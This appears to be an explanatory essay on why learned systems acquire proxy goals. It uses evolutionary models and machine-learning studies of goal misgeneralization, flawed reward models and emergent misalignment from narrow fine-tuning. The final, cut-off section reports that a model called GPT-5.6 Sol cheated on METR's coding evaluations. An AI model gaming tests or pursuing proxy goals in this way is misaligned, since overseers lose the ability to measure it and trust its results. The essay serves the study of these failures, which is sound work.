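A desire for fitness would have helped human ancestors only if they could have acted on it well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives reasons to think they could not. The paper is about *mesa-optimizers*, which are learned systems that search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by an internal standard, the system's acquired goal. Humans are the paper's example from biology because they make plans, whereas a plant mostly carries out responses that selection tuned in advance.

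### Search as a compressed policy

Suppose a training process rewards a program for getting through one long maze. The program could list every turn. If the route passes 5,000 forks with two branches each, and the correct turns follow no pattern, the list takes about 5,000 bits. Or it could look at the maze and search for a path to the exit, which takes a few lines of code however long the maze is. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a training process that favors short programs might produce the searcher, which could solve any maze despite training on only one.

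Like the program that tries every policy, the searcher is short, and it doesn't need a simulator of the maze because it can see the maze. But it has to compute its answer each time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on description length to favor search, and a penalty on running time to favor ready-made responses. The human genome is far too small to hold a separate setting for each synapse, so selection worked under a tight limit on length.

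Variety in the environment also favors search. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose a training process has *P* bits to spend, and the environment comes in *N* versions that each require a different policy. Building a system that can do *x* bits of its own searching costs *f*(*x*). The process divides whatever is left among the *N* versions, so the total for each version is

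(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Take *P* = 10,000 and, for illustration, *f*(*x*) = *x*². With 10 versions, the best design gets 5 bits from searching and about 998 from tuning in advance. With 100 versions, it gets 50 bits from searching and 75 from tuning. With 1,000 versions, the process should put everything into the ability to search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why a species that lives in many different conditions might benefit from a brain that plans.

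### The stubbed toe

A brain that plans needs a goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury would slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need this calculation. Selection has in effect replaced it, over many generations in which animals that avoided injury left more offspring.

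Hubinger and colleagues describe such a proxy as *pre-computation*. The child can use its limited thinking to work out how to avoid pain instead of whether pain matters. It also avoids the errors it would make in tracing the effects of each injury over twenty years. The proxy's relationship to fitness has to be fairly stable, but it can be imperfect if the proxy reduces computation enough. Hubinger and colleagues expect this reduction to be larger in more complex environments, which also supply more proxies to choose from.

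When the optimal policy is complex, selection can favor a goal that differs from the objective. Someone who wants to maximize fitness has to work out most of that policy from the definition of fitness and what they know about the world. They would have much less to work out if they wanted food, warmth and company instead, and in familiar surroundings they might do nearly as well.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that fitness would have taken more bits to specify as a goal. Early humans could see food and feel pain, so a short description was enough to pick these out in their sensory input. But they could not learn from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected the spread of their genes. To pursue fitness, they would have needed a model of both, specified entirely by the genome.

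The lack of a model of genes explains why nobody wanted inclusive fitness as biologists define it, but it is a weaker argument against rougher goals, such as having many grandchildren. People can see and count grandchildren, so that goal would need no model of DNA. A child with that goal would still have to work out how a stubbed toe affects the number of grandchildren they have decades later. The computation this requires counts against the simpler goals too.

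### Yudkowsky's historical account

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky puts more weight on the order in which brains evolved their abilities. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. A sugary apple in the fall becomes body fat, which helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. Early brains couldn't follow that chain of effects, but they could learn to get more of whatever tasted good. When human ancestors began to reason, they reasoned about how to get the things they already found rewarding. That was a much smaller change than replacing all those rewards with the single goal of fitness.

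Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who replaces the old rewards with stored facts, such as that fatty food usually improves fitness, and leaves the rest to reasoning. A person designed this way would eat in order to reproduce, and would investigate things because they knew that aimless investigation is often useful, without being curious by nature. He therefore thinks a pure fitness-maximizer is possible in principle, and that evolution did not produce one mainly because it cannot redesign a whole system at once.

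The two accounts differ over whether the substitute goals were a good design. Yudkowsky considers them largely a leftover and suggests that another billion years of selection might have removed them. On the pre-computation argument, they would remain useful for as long as thinking took a lot of time and resources. But the accounts overlap a good deal. Yudkowsky says that a person who tried to maximize fitness would fail badly without detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success, which biologists have only begun to acquire in the last century. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training by small changes will tend to produce proxies first. A system that pursues food needs to know how its actions lead to food, while one that pursues fitness also needs to know how food leads to fitness, which is useless knowledge until the system can get food.

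Neither account includes a measurement, and Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison with evolution no more than an evocative analogy. Other researchers have built models in which an agent that pursues an objective directly scores lower on it than an agent with a different goal. In these models, the direct approach does worse because of limited computation, missing information, or the effect of an agent's goals on its rivals.

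### Limited computation

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards selection should build into an animal that learns. An agent lives in an environment drawn at random from some set, and learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. A separate fitness function scores its whole life. The *optimal reward function* is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

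*r*\* = the reward function *r* that maximizes the average of *F*(*h*),

where *h* is the history of a life guided by *r*, and *F*(*h*) is its fitness. Nothing in the definition requires *r*\* to resemble *F*. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the choice of such a function the *optimal reward problem*.

In the main experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares with walls between its four quarters. One corner held food and another held water, and their positions varied between lives. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Hunger returned one step after a meal, so each meal earned one point. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step.

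Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent with this reward function receives less reward when it is hungry and thirsty than when it is only hungry, although fitness depends on food alone. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

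In a second experiment, food was inside boxes and was absent for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which would have looked like play to an observer, and they could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

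The substitute rewards helped because the agent's life was short. Given enough experience, the learning method used here finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so an agent rewarded only for food would eventually learn to drink. An agent with a built-in dislike of thirst doesn't have to discover that it needs to drink, which is true in every environment. It still has to learn where the water is, because a built-in reward could not provide that information.

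Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, directly varied how much computation an agent could do. The agent was a simulated bird on a nine-square grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and after the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. The bird always knew where the worm was but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was further away than that, every plan looked equally worthless, so the bird moved at random.

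The substitute reward combined the reward for worms with a bonus for any action that the bird had not taken recently in its current square. Sorg and colleagues tuned the balance between the two for each planning depth. A bird that could not plan moved randomly with or without the bonus. At intermediate depths, the substitute helped greatly because it led the bird to explore new squares systematically until the bird was close enough to a worm to plan a route. In some cases, a bird with the substitute did at least as well as one that was rewarded only for worms but could plan two steps further ahead.

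The advantage disappeared at a depth of eight steps, the furthest a bird ever needed to look ahead to reach a worm. At that depth or beyond, a bird that wanted only worms behaved optimally. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent with no limits gains nothing from a goal different from its designer's.

In the next experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see the worm only when they were on the same square, and it kept no record of which corridors it had checked. Over 200,000 steps, a bird moving at random ate about 1,200 worms, and one that wanted only worms ate fewer than two. Extra planning didn't help the worm-seeker because its model of the world was wrong. With the bonus for neglected actions, the same bird ate about 14,900. A bird that remembered where it had looked ate about 23,000.

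### Missing information

Suppose an animal comes across food 100 times. Eating raises its fitness by one unit on 80 of those occasions and lowers it by one unit on the other 20, when the food is spoiled or a predator is watching. If the animal's goal is food, it eats every time and gains 80 − 20 = 60 units.

A fitness-seeker eats only when it judges that eating will raise its fitness. Suppose its judgment is right 70% of the time, on good and bad occasions alike. It eats on 56 of the good occasions and 6 of the bad ones and gains 50 units, so it loses to the food-seeker. If its accuracy is *a*, it gains

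80*a* − 20(1 − *a*) = 100*a* − 20,

which equals 60 when *a* is 0.8. The fitness-seeker does worse below 80% accuracy and better above it.

| Accuracy of judgment | Food-seeker | Fitness-seeker that trusts its judgment | Fitness-seeker that also knows 80% of meals are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 70% | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 80% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 100% | 60 | 80 | 80 |

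The fitness-seeker in the third column loses because it doesn't know how common good meals are or how reliable its own judgment is. In the last column, an animal that knows both ignores any judgment less than 80% accurate and eats. It never does worse than the food-seeker, which shows that noise alone does not make the fitness-seeker lose.

The threshold also depends on the environment. If each bad meal subtracted four units instead of one, the food-seeker would gain nothing overall, and the fitness-seeker would do better with any accuracy above 50%. If a bad meal still subtracted one unit but only 40 meals in 100 were good, the food-seeker would lose 20 units, while a fitness-seeker with 70% accuracy would gain 10. But if each judgment used up 0.05 units in time and energy, the fitness-seeker in the original example would need 85% accuracy to match the food-seeker.

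Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a general version of this argument. An animal can accept an option, such as a meal, or reject it. It then survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It sees a noisy signal of each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other. The animal values success at 1, and it may also get a value *y* from the act of eating itself. An animal with *y* = 0 cares only about success. If δ is the estimated advantage of accepting, the animal accepts whenever

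*y* + δ > 0.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that fitness is highest when *y* satisfies

average of (*p* − *q*), given that δ = −*y*, = 0.

When δ = −*y*, the animal is undecided. The condition requires that accepting and rejecting actually be equally good on average in these cases. If eating is in fact better whenever the animal is undecided, a stronger taste for food will improve its choices. A value of zero for this taste is best only if the animal's estimates are right when it sees no difference between the options. An animal that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world therefore does best wanting only descendants.

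In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal sees it perfectly. *q* is always 1/3, but the animal doesn't know this and receives a meaningless signal that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An animal that cares only about success accepts when *p* is above the signal and succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste for eating is *y* = 1/3, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%. If the animal knew that *q* was 1/3, it would succeed about 55.6% of the time. The taste for eating therefore recovers almost half of what the animal loses by not knowing *q*.

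The reward *y* should be largest where the animal's own estimates are least informative, which need not be where the act is most useful. Even a vital act may need no reward of its own if the animal understands what it leads to. For example, selection need not make courtship enjoyable if the animal enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Suppose the true advantage of an act averages 0.1 + *b*δ, where δ is the animal's estimate and a small *b* means that the estimate carries little information. The best reward is then 0.1/*b*, which is 0.2 if *b* = 0.5 but 1 if *b* = 0.1. A reward of 1 is as large as the value of success itself and outweighs almost any estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't stop blinking for more than a few seconds, since they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that stopping would be wise.

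Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection gave animals stronger tastes instead of better knowledge because tastes are much easier to adjust. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, selection will favor whichever taste works best, however complicated the connection between eating carrots and having offspring. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body, selection would have to search a vastly larger space of designs. They point out that a fairly complete account of basic grammar fills a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. An individual can't learn all of this for itself either. For example, a person who has seen only good harvests has no way to discover that famine can follow generations of plenty.

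Samuelson and Swinkels concede that real animals don't use one rule for every signal, but they think the rules must still be coarse compared with the variety of situations an animal meets, which is all the argument requires. The argument also implies that the substitute goals will differ from one setting to another. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a hunting trip but poor information about whether to eat the steak in front of him. Selection can improve both choices by making him miserable when he passes up food he can see and smell. He will then eat the steak almost regardless of what he believes, but still use what he knows to decide whether to hunt. They offer this as one reason people find cashews hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. Selection for a goal that fits in a sentence can therefore produce a long list of tastes that depend on the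 setting.

### Goals that change how rivals behave

The third reason is that others may treat an animal differently because of what it wants. For example, a rival may back away from an animal known to be willing to fight. This reason applies even to an animal with perfect information and unlimited time to think.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, model players who choose their actions to maximize a perceived payoff, which is their true payoff plus a bias. The bias might represent spite, altruism or overconfidence. Selection acts on the true payoffs. In their worked example, each of two players chooses a level of effort, *x* for one and *z* for the other. The first player's true payoff is

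(α − *bz* − *x*)*x*,

where α is the initial return on effort and *b* measures how much the rival's effort reduces it. An overconfident player thinks that α is larger than it is, by an amount τ.

Let α = 19 and *b* = 1/2. Two unbiased players each choose an effort of 7.6 and get 57.76. Now suppose one of them has a bias of τ = 1 and the other can see it. The biased player works harder, at about 8.13, and the unbiased one responds by cutting back to about 7.47. The true payoffs are:

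| Player's own bias | Payoff against an unbiased rival | Payoff against a rival with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.76 | 55.75 |
| τ = 1 | 58.02 | 56.00 |

The biased player does better against either rival, so overconfidence spreads. The paper's general formula for the bias at which selection settles is *b*²α/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²), which equals 1 for these numbers. Once everyone has this bias, each player gets 56 instead of 57.76, so selection has favored a trait that leaves the whole population worse off, as it did with the hawks.

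Overconfidence helps a player only because the rival reacts to it. If the rival could not detect the bias and kept its effort at 7.6, the overconfident player would choose 8.1 and get 57.51, which is 0.25 less than an unbiased player would get. A bias one-tenth as large would reduce this loss to one-hundredth, or 0.0025, but would still bring a net gain of about 0.05 if the rival could see it.

Heifetz and colleagues use this difference in scale to prove a general theorem. An unbiased player is at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a very small bias directly reduces its payoff by almost nothing. The rival's reaction usually changes the payoff by much more. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every type of bias, a player therefore benefits from some amount of bias in one direction or the other. Selection will not produce a population that simply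 maximizes its true payoff.

The theorem covers games in which players can vary their actions by small amounts, and it assumes that they can see each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues show that the overconfident players in their example survive even if rivals see the bias only imperfectly. In related models by other economists, however, maximizing the true payoff is stable when preferences are completely hidden. So how much this reason contributed to human motives depends on how well people could read one another. It might help explain anger, pride or loyalty, which others can often see, but it does little to explain a taste for sugar, which would be useful even to someone living alone.

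### A learner with ample computation and a written objective

Human ancestors had slow brains and no definition of fitness. A learner with plenty of computing power and the ability to read a description of its objective would escape some but not all of these difficulties.

The description would remove the need for an innate model of genes, since a person can learn what inclusive fitness is from a biology textbook. But the description would not by itself remove any of the three reasons, because the agents in these models already have the exact objective. The bird that starves in the corridor wants only worms, the animal with *y* = 0 in the model of Samuelson and Swinkels values only success, and the unbiased player in the effort game knows its true payoff perfectly. Each of them gets a lower score than a competitor with a different goal.

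Ample computation weakens the first reason more than the others. In the experiment on planning depth, the substitute reward became useless once the bird could look eight steps ahead. But the amount of computation needed depends on the task. Eight steps were enough on a grid of nine squares, whereas no known method can play perfect chess in a practical amount of time, and the effect of a stubbed toe on reproduction is twenty years away. A learner with far more computing power than any animal may still save computation by pursuing proxies. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a penalty on running time would encourage this, even if the proxy scored slightly worse than the objective.

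Missing information is less of a problem if the learner also knows a great deal about the world. It might learn from a large library that food is safe 80% of the time, or that famine can follow plenty, which it could not learn from a definition of fitness. With that knowledge and enough computation to apply it, the learner would move from the third column of the food table to the fourth and would no longer lose to the food-seeker. It would still be at a disadvantage wherever its knowledge was wrong and it didn't know how wrong, as might happen in circumstances nobody had written about.

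Giving the learner more computation or a written objective does not weaken the strategic reason for substitute goals. The players in the effort game calculate perfectly, and the overconfident one still wins. If rivals could also read the learner's objective, they could predict its responses more easily, and a bias helps when rivals can predict those responses. The strategic reason disappears when the learner's goals are hidden or when nobody else's behavior depends on them.

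Even when none of the three reasons applies, the learner may not acquire the intended goal, because pursuing the objective may work only as well as pursuing a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, which always works after a ten-second delay. The objective is to have the lamp on. A system that wants light and a system that wants to press buttons will both press the button as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the environment contains enough information to distinguish the two goals. But a training process that scores only behavior will give both systems the same score.

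## Machine learning experiments on short objectives

A reward for keeping a lamp on fits in one line of code. AI researchers have trained many systems on similarly short rewards, often in simulated worlds where they can record everything the system does. In some experiments, the behavior became far more complex than the reward. In others, the system scored well in training but turned out to be pursuing something other than the rewarded goal.

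### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of 10 for going outside an 18-meter square.

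The world contained movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls, and the agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to prepare. All the agents used the same neural network, and each team's opponents improved as it did. The reward did not mention boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

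| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
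| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Riding a box worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on the box it was gripping. Baker and colleagues had expected the defense against ramps to be the last new strategy.

The reward stayed the same, but each team's environment changed whenever the other team learned something, as it does for coevolving predators and prey. When Baker and colleagues randomized the environment less, fewer strategies appeared, and the hiders sometimes ended up running away with a box as a shield. This is consistent with the bound on policy complexity, which is lower for a simpler environment.

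Baker and colleagues did not measure the description length of the policies. The network's 1.6 million parameters take up about 51 million bits at 32 bits each, but this is only an upper limit on the description length. In principle, a much shorter program could contain the simulator and the learning method and regenerate the network by repeating the training. This program would have to run for a long time, since reaching even the fourth strategy took 31.7 billion frames of simulated play. The policy may therefore be deep in Bennett's sense.

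### The claim that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed a much broader hypothesis, that all the abilities people associate with intelligence, including language and social skill, can arise from maximizing a reward in a rich environment.

One example from Silver and colleagues is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by trial and error. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero discovered new openings and learned how local battles affect each other across the board. The same method produced different skills in chess. The researchers argue that a squirrel maximizing only its own satiation would likewise have to recognize good nuts, remember where it had hidden them and bluff rivals that might steal them.

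They attribute this sophistication to the complexity of the environment, and they expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. A kitchen robot would have to recognize a dirty fork whether it was rewarded for cleanliness or for positive feedback from its owner. If they are right, a system's abilities are weak evidence about its goal.

*Reward is enough* argues from examples and does not report a new experiment. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that its hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and rests on repeated assertion. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the assumption that a single number can serve as the reward. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of several aims, and treat methods that keep the aims separate as solutions to special cases. A designer who combines aims this way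 must decide in advance how much each is worth. For example, the reward for a kitchen robot would have to specify how much mess justifies a small risk of burning a child. Each such decision makes the objective longer to state.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Finding those factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in order takes 23 divisions, and the difference grows rapidly for longer numbers. A problem has a *generation–verification gap* when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A reward may likewise be easier to learn than the policy that maximizes it, because the reward only has to check the behavior that the policy produces.

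Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made a similar claim in 2000 in their work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from an agent's behavior. They called the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, a program that infers how much a human driver values speed, comfort and distance from other cars can calculate what to do on a new road, while one that copies the driver's movements has learned only what to do in situations like those in its training data.

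However, the same behavior can be optimal under more than one reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where Ng and Russell made the claim, describes this as a key difficulty. For instance, if the reward is zero for every outcome, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among candidate rewards, such as preferring one under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

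Developers have since made learned rewards a standard part of training language models, the systems behind chatbots. They take a model that can already write and *fine-tune* it, or train it further, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They can train the model directly to make the preferred answers more likely. Alternatively, they can train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

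The indirect method usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from the same pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that under ideal conditions the two methods reach the same result if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. They then compared the methods on summarizing posts, using the same human judgments, training formula and number of updates for both. In the indirect method, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post and learned from the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o, another language model, as the judge, the indirect method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this advantage stayed roughly constant when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the data.

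They tested several explanations for why the indirect method won. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the explanation that the model benefited from practicing on more examples. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking out the best summary as reward models of the same size as the policy. This supports the generation–verification gap, since it suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

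Their preferred explanation is that the indirect method has less to search through. Training first finds a relatively simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then looks only for a policy that scores well under that model. The direct method has to find the right policy among all possible ones. In their example of a maze, a few successful routes, each preferred to anything else, are enough for a reward model to learn what counts as success. Learning the best policy directly requires data on which direction is better at every square.

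This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when the reward is as complex as the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction by simplifying the policy in one experiment and complicating the reward in another:

| Task | What changed | Advantage of the indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | Nothing | 10 to 12 points |
| Two-word summaries | Simpler policy | About 1 point |
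| Summaries scored by their overlap with a human-written one | More complicated reward | None |

A two-word summary needs hardly any planning, so writing one is about as easy as judging one. In the overlap task, the score counts how many words of the summary appear, in order, in a particular human-written summary. A judge needs a table of the human summaries to compute this score, and anyone with that table can get a perfect score by copying from it. Further direct training raised the model's score slightly, so the failure to improve was not because the model had already reached the best possible score.

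Each of these tests changes one of the two complexities, but also changes other things. For example, GPT-4o supplied the preferences for two-word summaries, whereas people supplied them for ordinary summaries. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the alternatives.

The gap Swamy and colleagues describe also concerns computation more than description length. A language model's environment is very simple, because each action just adds a piece of text to what is already there. The bound on policy complexity therefore implies that the best policy takes few more bits to describe than the reward, given the post to be summarized. Swamy and colleagues instead measure simplicity by the depth of a circuit, which is the number of operations it must perform one after another. A reward can be much simpler than its policy in this sense even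 if both have short descriptions. Their experiments measured the quality of the summaries, so the results don't show what goal, if any, the models had acquired.

### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents trained on a short reward would pursue what the reward was for. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to earn points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

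This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended objective. The coin still influenced the agents somewhat, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

To find out what the agents were pursuing, Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that agents could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but the agents kept moving right and went through it all 114 times they reached it. The training method also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent will get. Its estimates were highest for positions beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

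The same reward produced better results with more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it in new levels, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that continued to learn in the test levels also generalized correctly, although it received no reward information there.

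The objective was stated the same way in the failures and the successes, so its length can't explain the difference. But moving the coin also changed the policy that the training levels required. An agent could get full reward by going right and avoiding obstacles when the coin was always at the end, but it also had to look for the coin when the position was random. The agents therefore learned the intended goal more reliably when training required a slightly more complex policy. Moving the coin also made the training levels more varied, and the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of complexity.

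Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the objective, either because the proxies involve simpler features or because they bring rewards more often. In another of their games, agents scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to collect every key they could find. When keys outnumbered chests, these agents went out of their way to gather keys they could never use.

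Agents can learn to rely on a proxy even when it is imperfect. In a maze game, agents trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a larger area around the corner, agents still relied on location until the area was quite large.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line. They then offered the agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and the agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are about equally short in English, so length doesn't explain why the agents usually followed color. The result depended on which feature the agents learned more readily with this network and training method.

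### A reward model that looked for an empty grid

Reward models can make the same kind of mistake as agents. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that such mistakes may be easier to find by examining the reward model than the policy trained on it. They expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand, but to stay at roughly the same level of complexity while the policies of more capable systems become increasingly complex.

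In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues used a grid of 11 by 11 squares with a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. An agent received a reward of 1 when it moved onto the block and covered it, and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model on the correct rewards, using pictures of the grid before and after each move. The model predicted the rewards closely, but they found that almost all the pixels that affected its output were in the second picture. The correct rule also needs the first picture, to show where the block was before the agent covered it.

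They suspected that the model had learned to give a reward whenever no goal block was visible. This works in training, because the block disappears from view only when the agent is standing on it. They tested the idea with pictures that could not occur in the game:

| Picture shown to the reward model | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent on one of two goal blocks | 1 | Close to 0 |
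| Agent on one of many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The correct reward can be stated in one sentence, and the model learned from error-free examples of it. The model still learned a different rule, which uses one picture, while the correct reward uses two.

Despite this mistake, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the correct one, even on a grid with two goal blocks. Each visible block lowered the model's output, so covering either block still raised it. But a wrong objective that produces the right policy in one environment can produce a useless one in another. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing under the correct reward.

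Michaud and colleagues also trained reward models on Atari video games. In Seaquest, the model relied mostly on the score display, which changed as soon as the player earned a point. In Breakout, the display changed one step too late to be useful, so the model tracked the ball instead.

### Simplicity relative to a pretrained model

CoinRun agents start training with no knowledge of the world. A pretrained language model has already learned from a large body of text, so the difficulty of teaching it a new behavior may depend on how much that behavior differs from what the model can already do. One measure of this difference is the conditional description length K(behavior | model), the length of the shortest program that produces the new behavior when it can use the old model without counting the model's length.

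Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts had not expected the result. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, for instance, may also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

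Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied why the model doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. They found that it can learn this narrow behavior, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. Roughly, a stable solution keeps working after small changes to the model's parameters, and an efficient one fits the examples with a smaller change to the model. An earlier post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains that they produced the narrow behavior by penalizing changes to the model's behavior in other areas. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally.

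The change to the model can be very small. Researchers often fine-tune a model by leaving its parameters unchanged and training an *adapter*, a small set of adjustments. If a layer of the model contains a 4,000 by 4,000 table of numbers, changing each one separately takes 16 million numbers. The smallest kind of adapter, rank-1, adjusts the whole table with two lists of 4,000 numbers, or 8,000 in all. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that earlier studies produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. At 16 bits per number, an adapter of this size would take 128,000 bits, which puts an upper limit on K(behavior | model) far below the size of the model. But the narrow behavior also fits in a rank-1 adapter, so this limit does not show which behavior is simpler.

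The narrow rule is longer in ordinary language, because "give harmful advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise" contains a condition that "give harmful advice" lacks. A commenter on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* suggests a similar explanation. To learn a conditional policy, a model has to connect its answers to the kind of question, whereas a change of personality applies to every question. The commenter admits the distinction is not sharp, since some personalities are conditional.

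If the general rule is shorter even without the pretrained model, the result does not show that pretraining made the difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that pretraining matters. They recorded the internal activity of models as they read test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. So what a model has already learned helps predict how the narrow training will spread. They also tried different training schedules to look for a solution that fit the narrow examples equally well with less general harm, but found no strong case of one.

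Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent realignment came from a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It describes the reason for the broad spread as still contested.

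What counts as broad is also disputed. Soligo replied to one critic that her group defines domains by subject matter, so a spread from bad medical advice to harmful answers on other subjects counts as crossing domains. The evidence that general misalignment is easier to learn is therefore strongest for cases like this one, where the model gives advice in both training and testing.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of its cheating

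METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and estimates each model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

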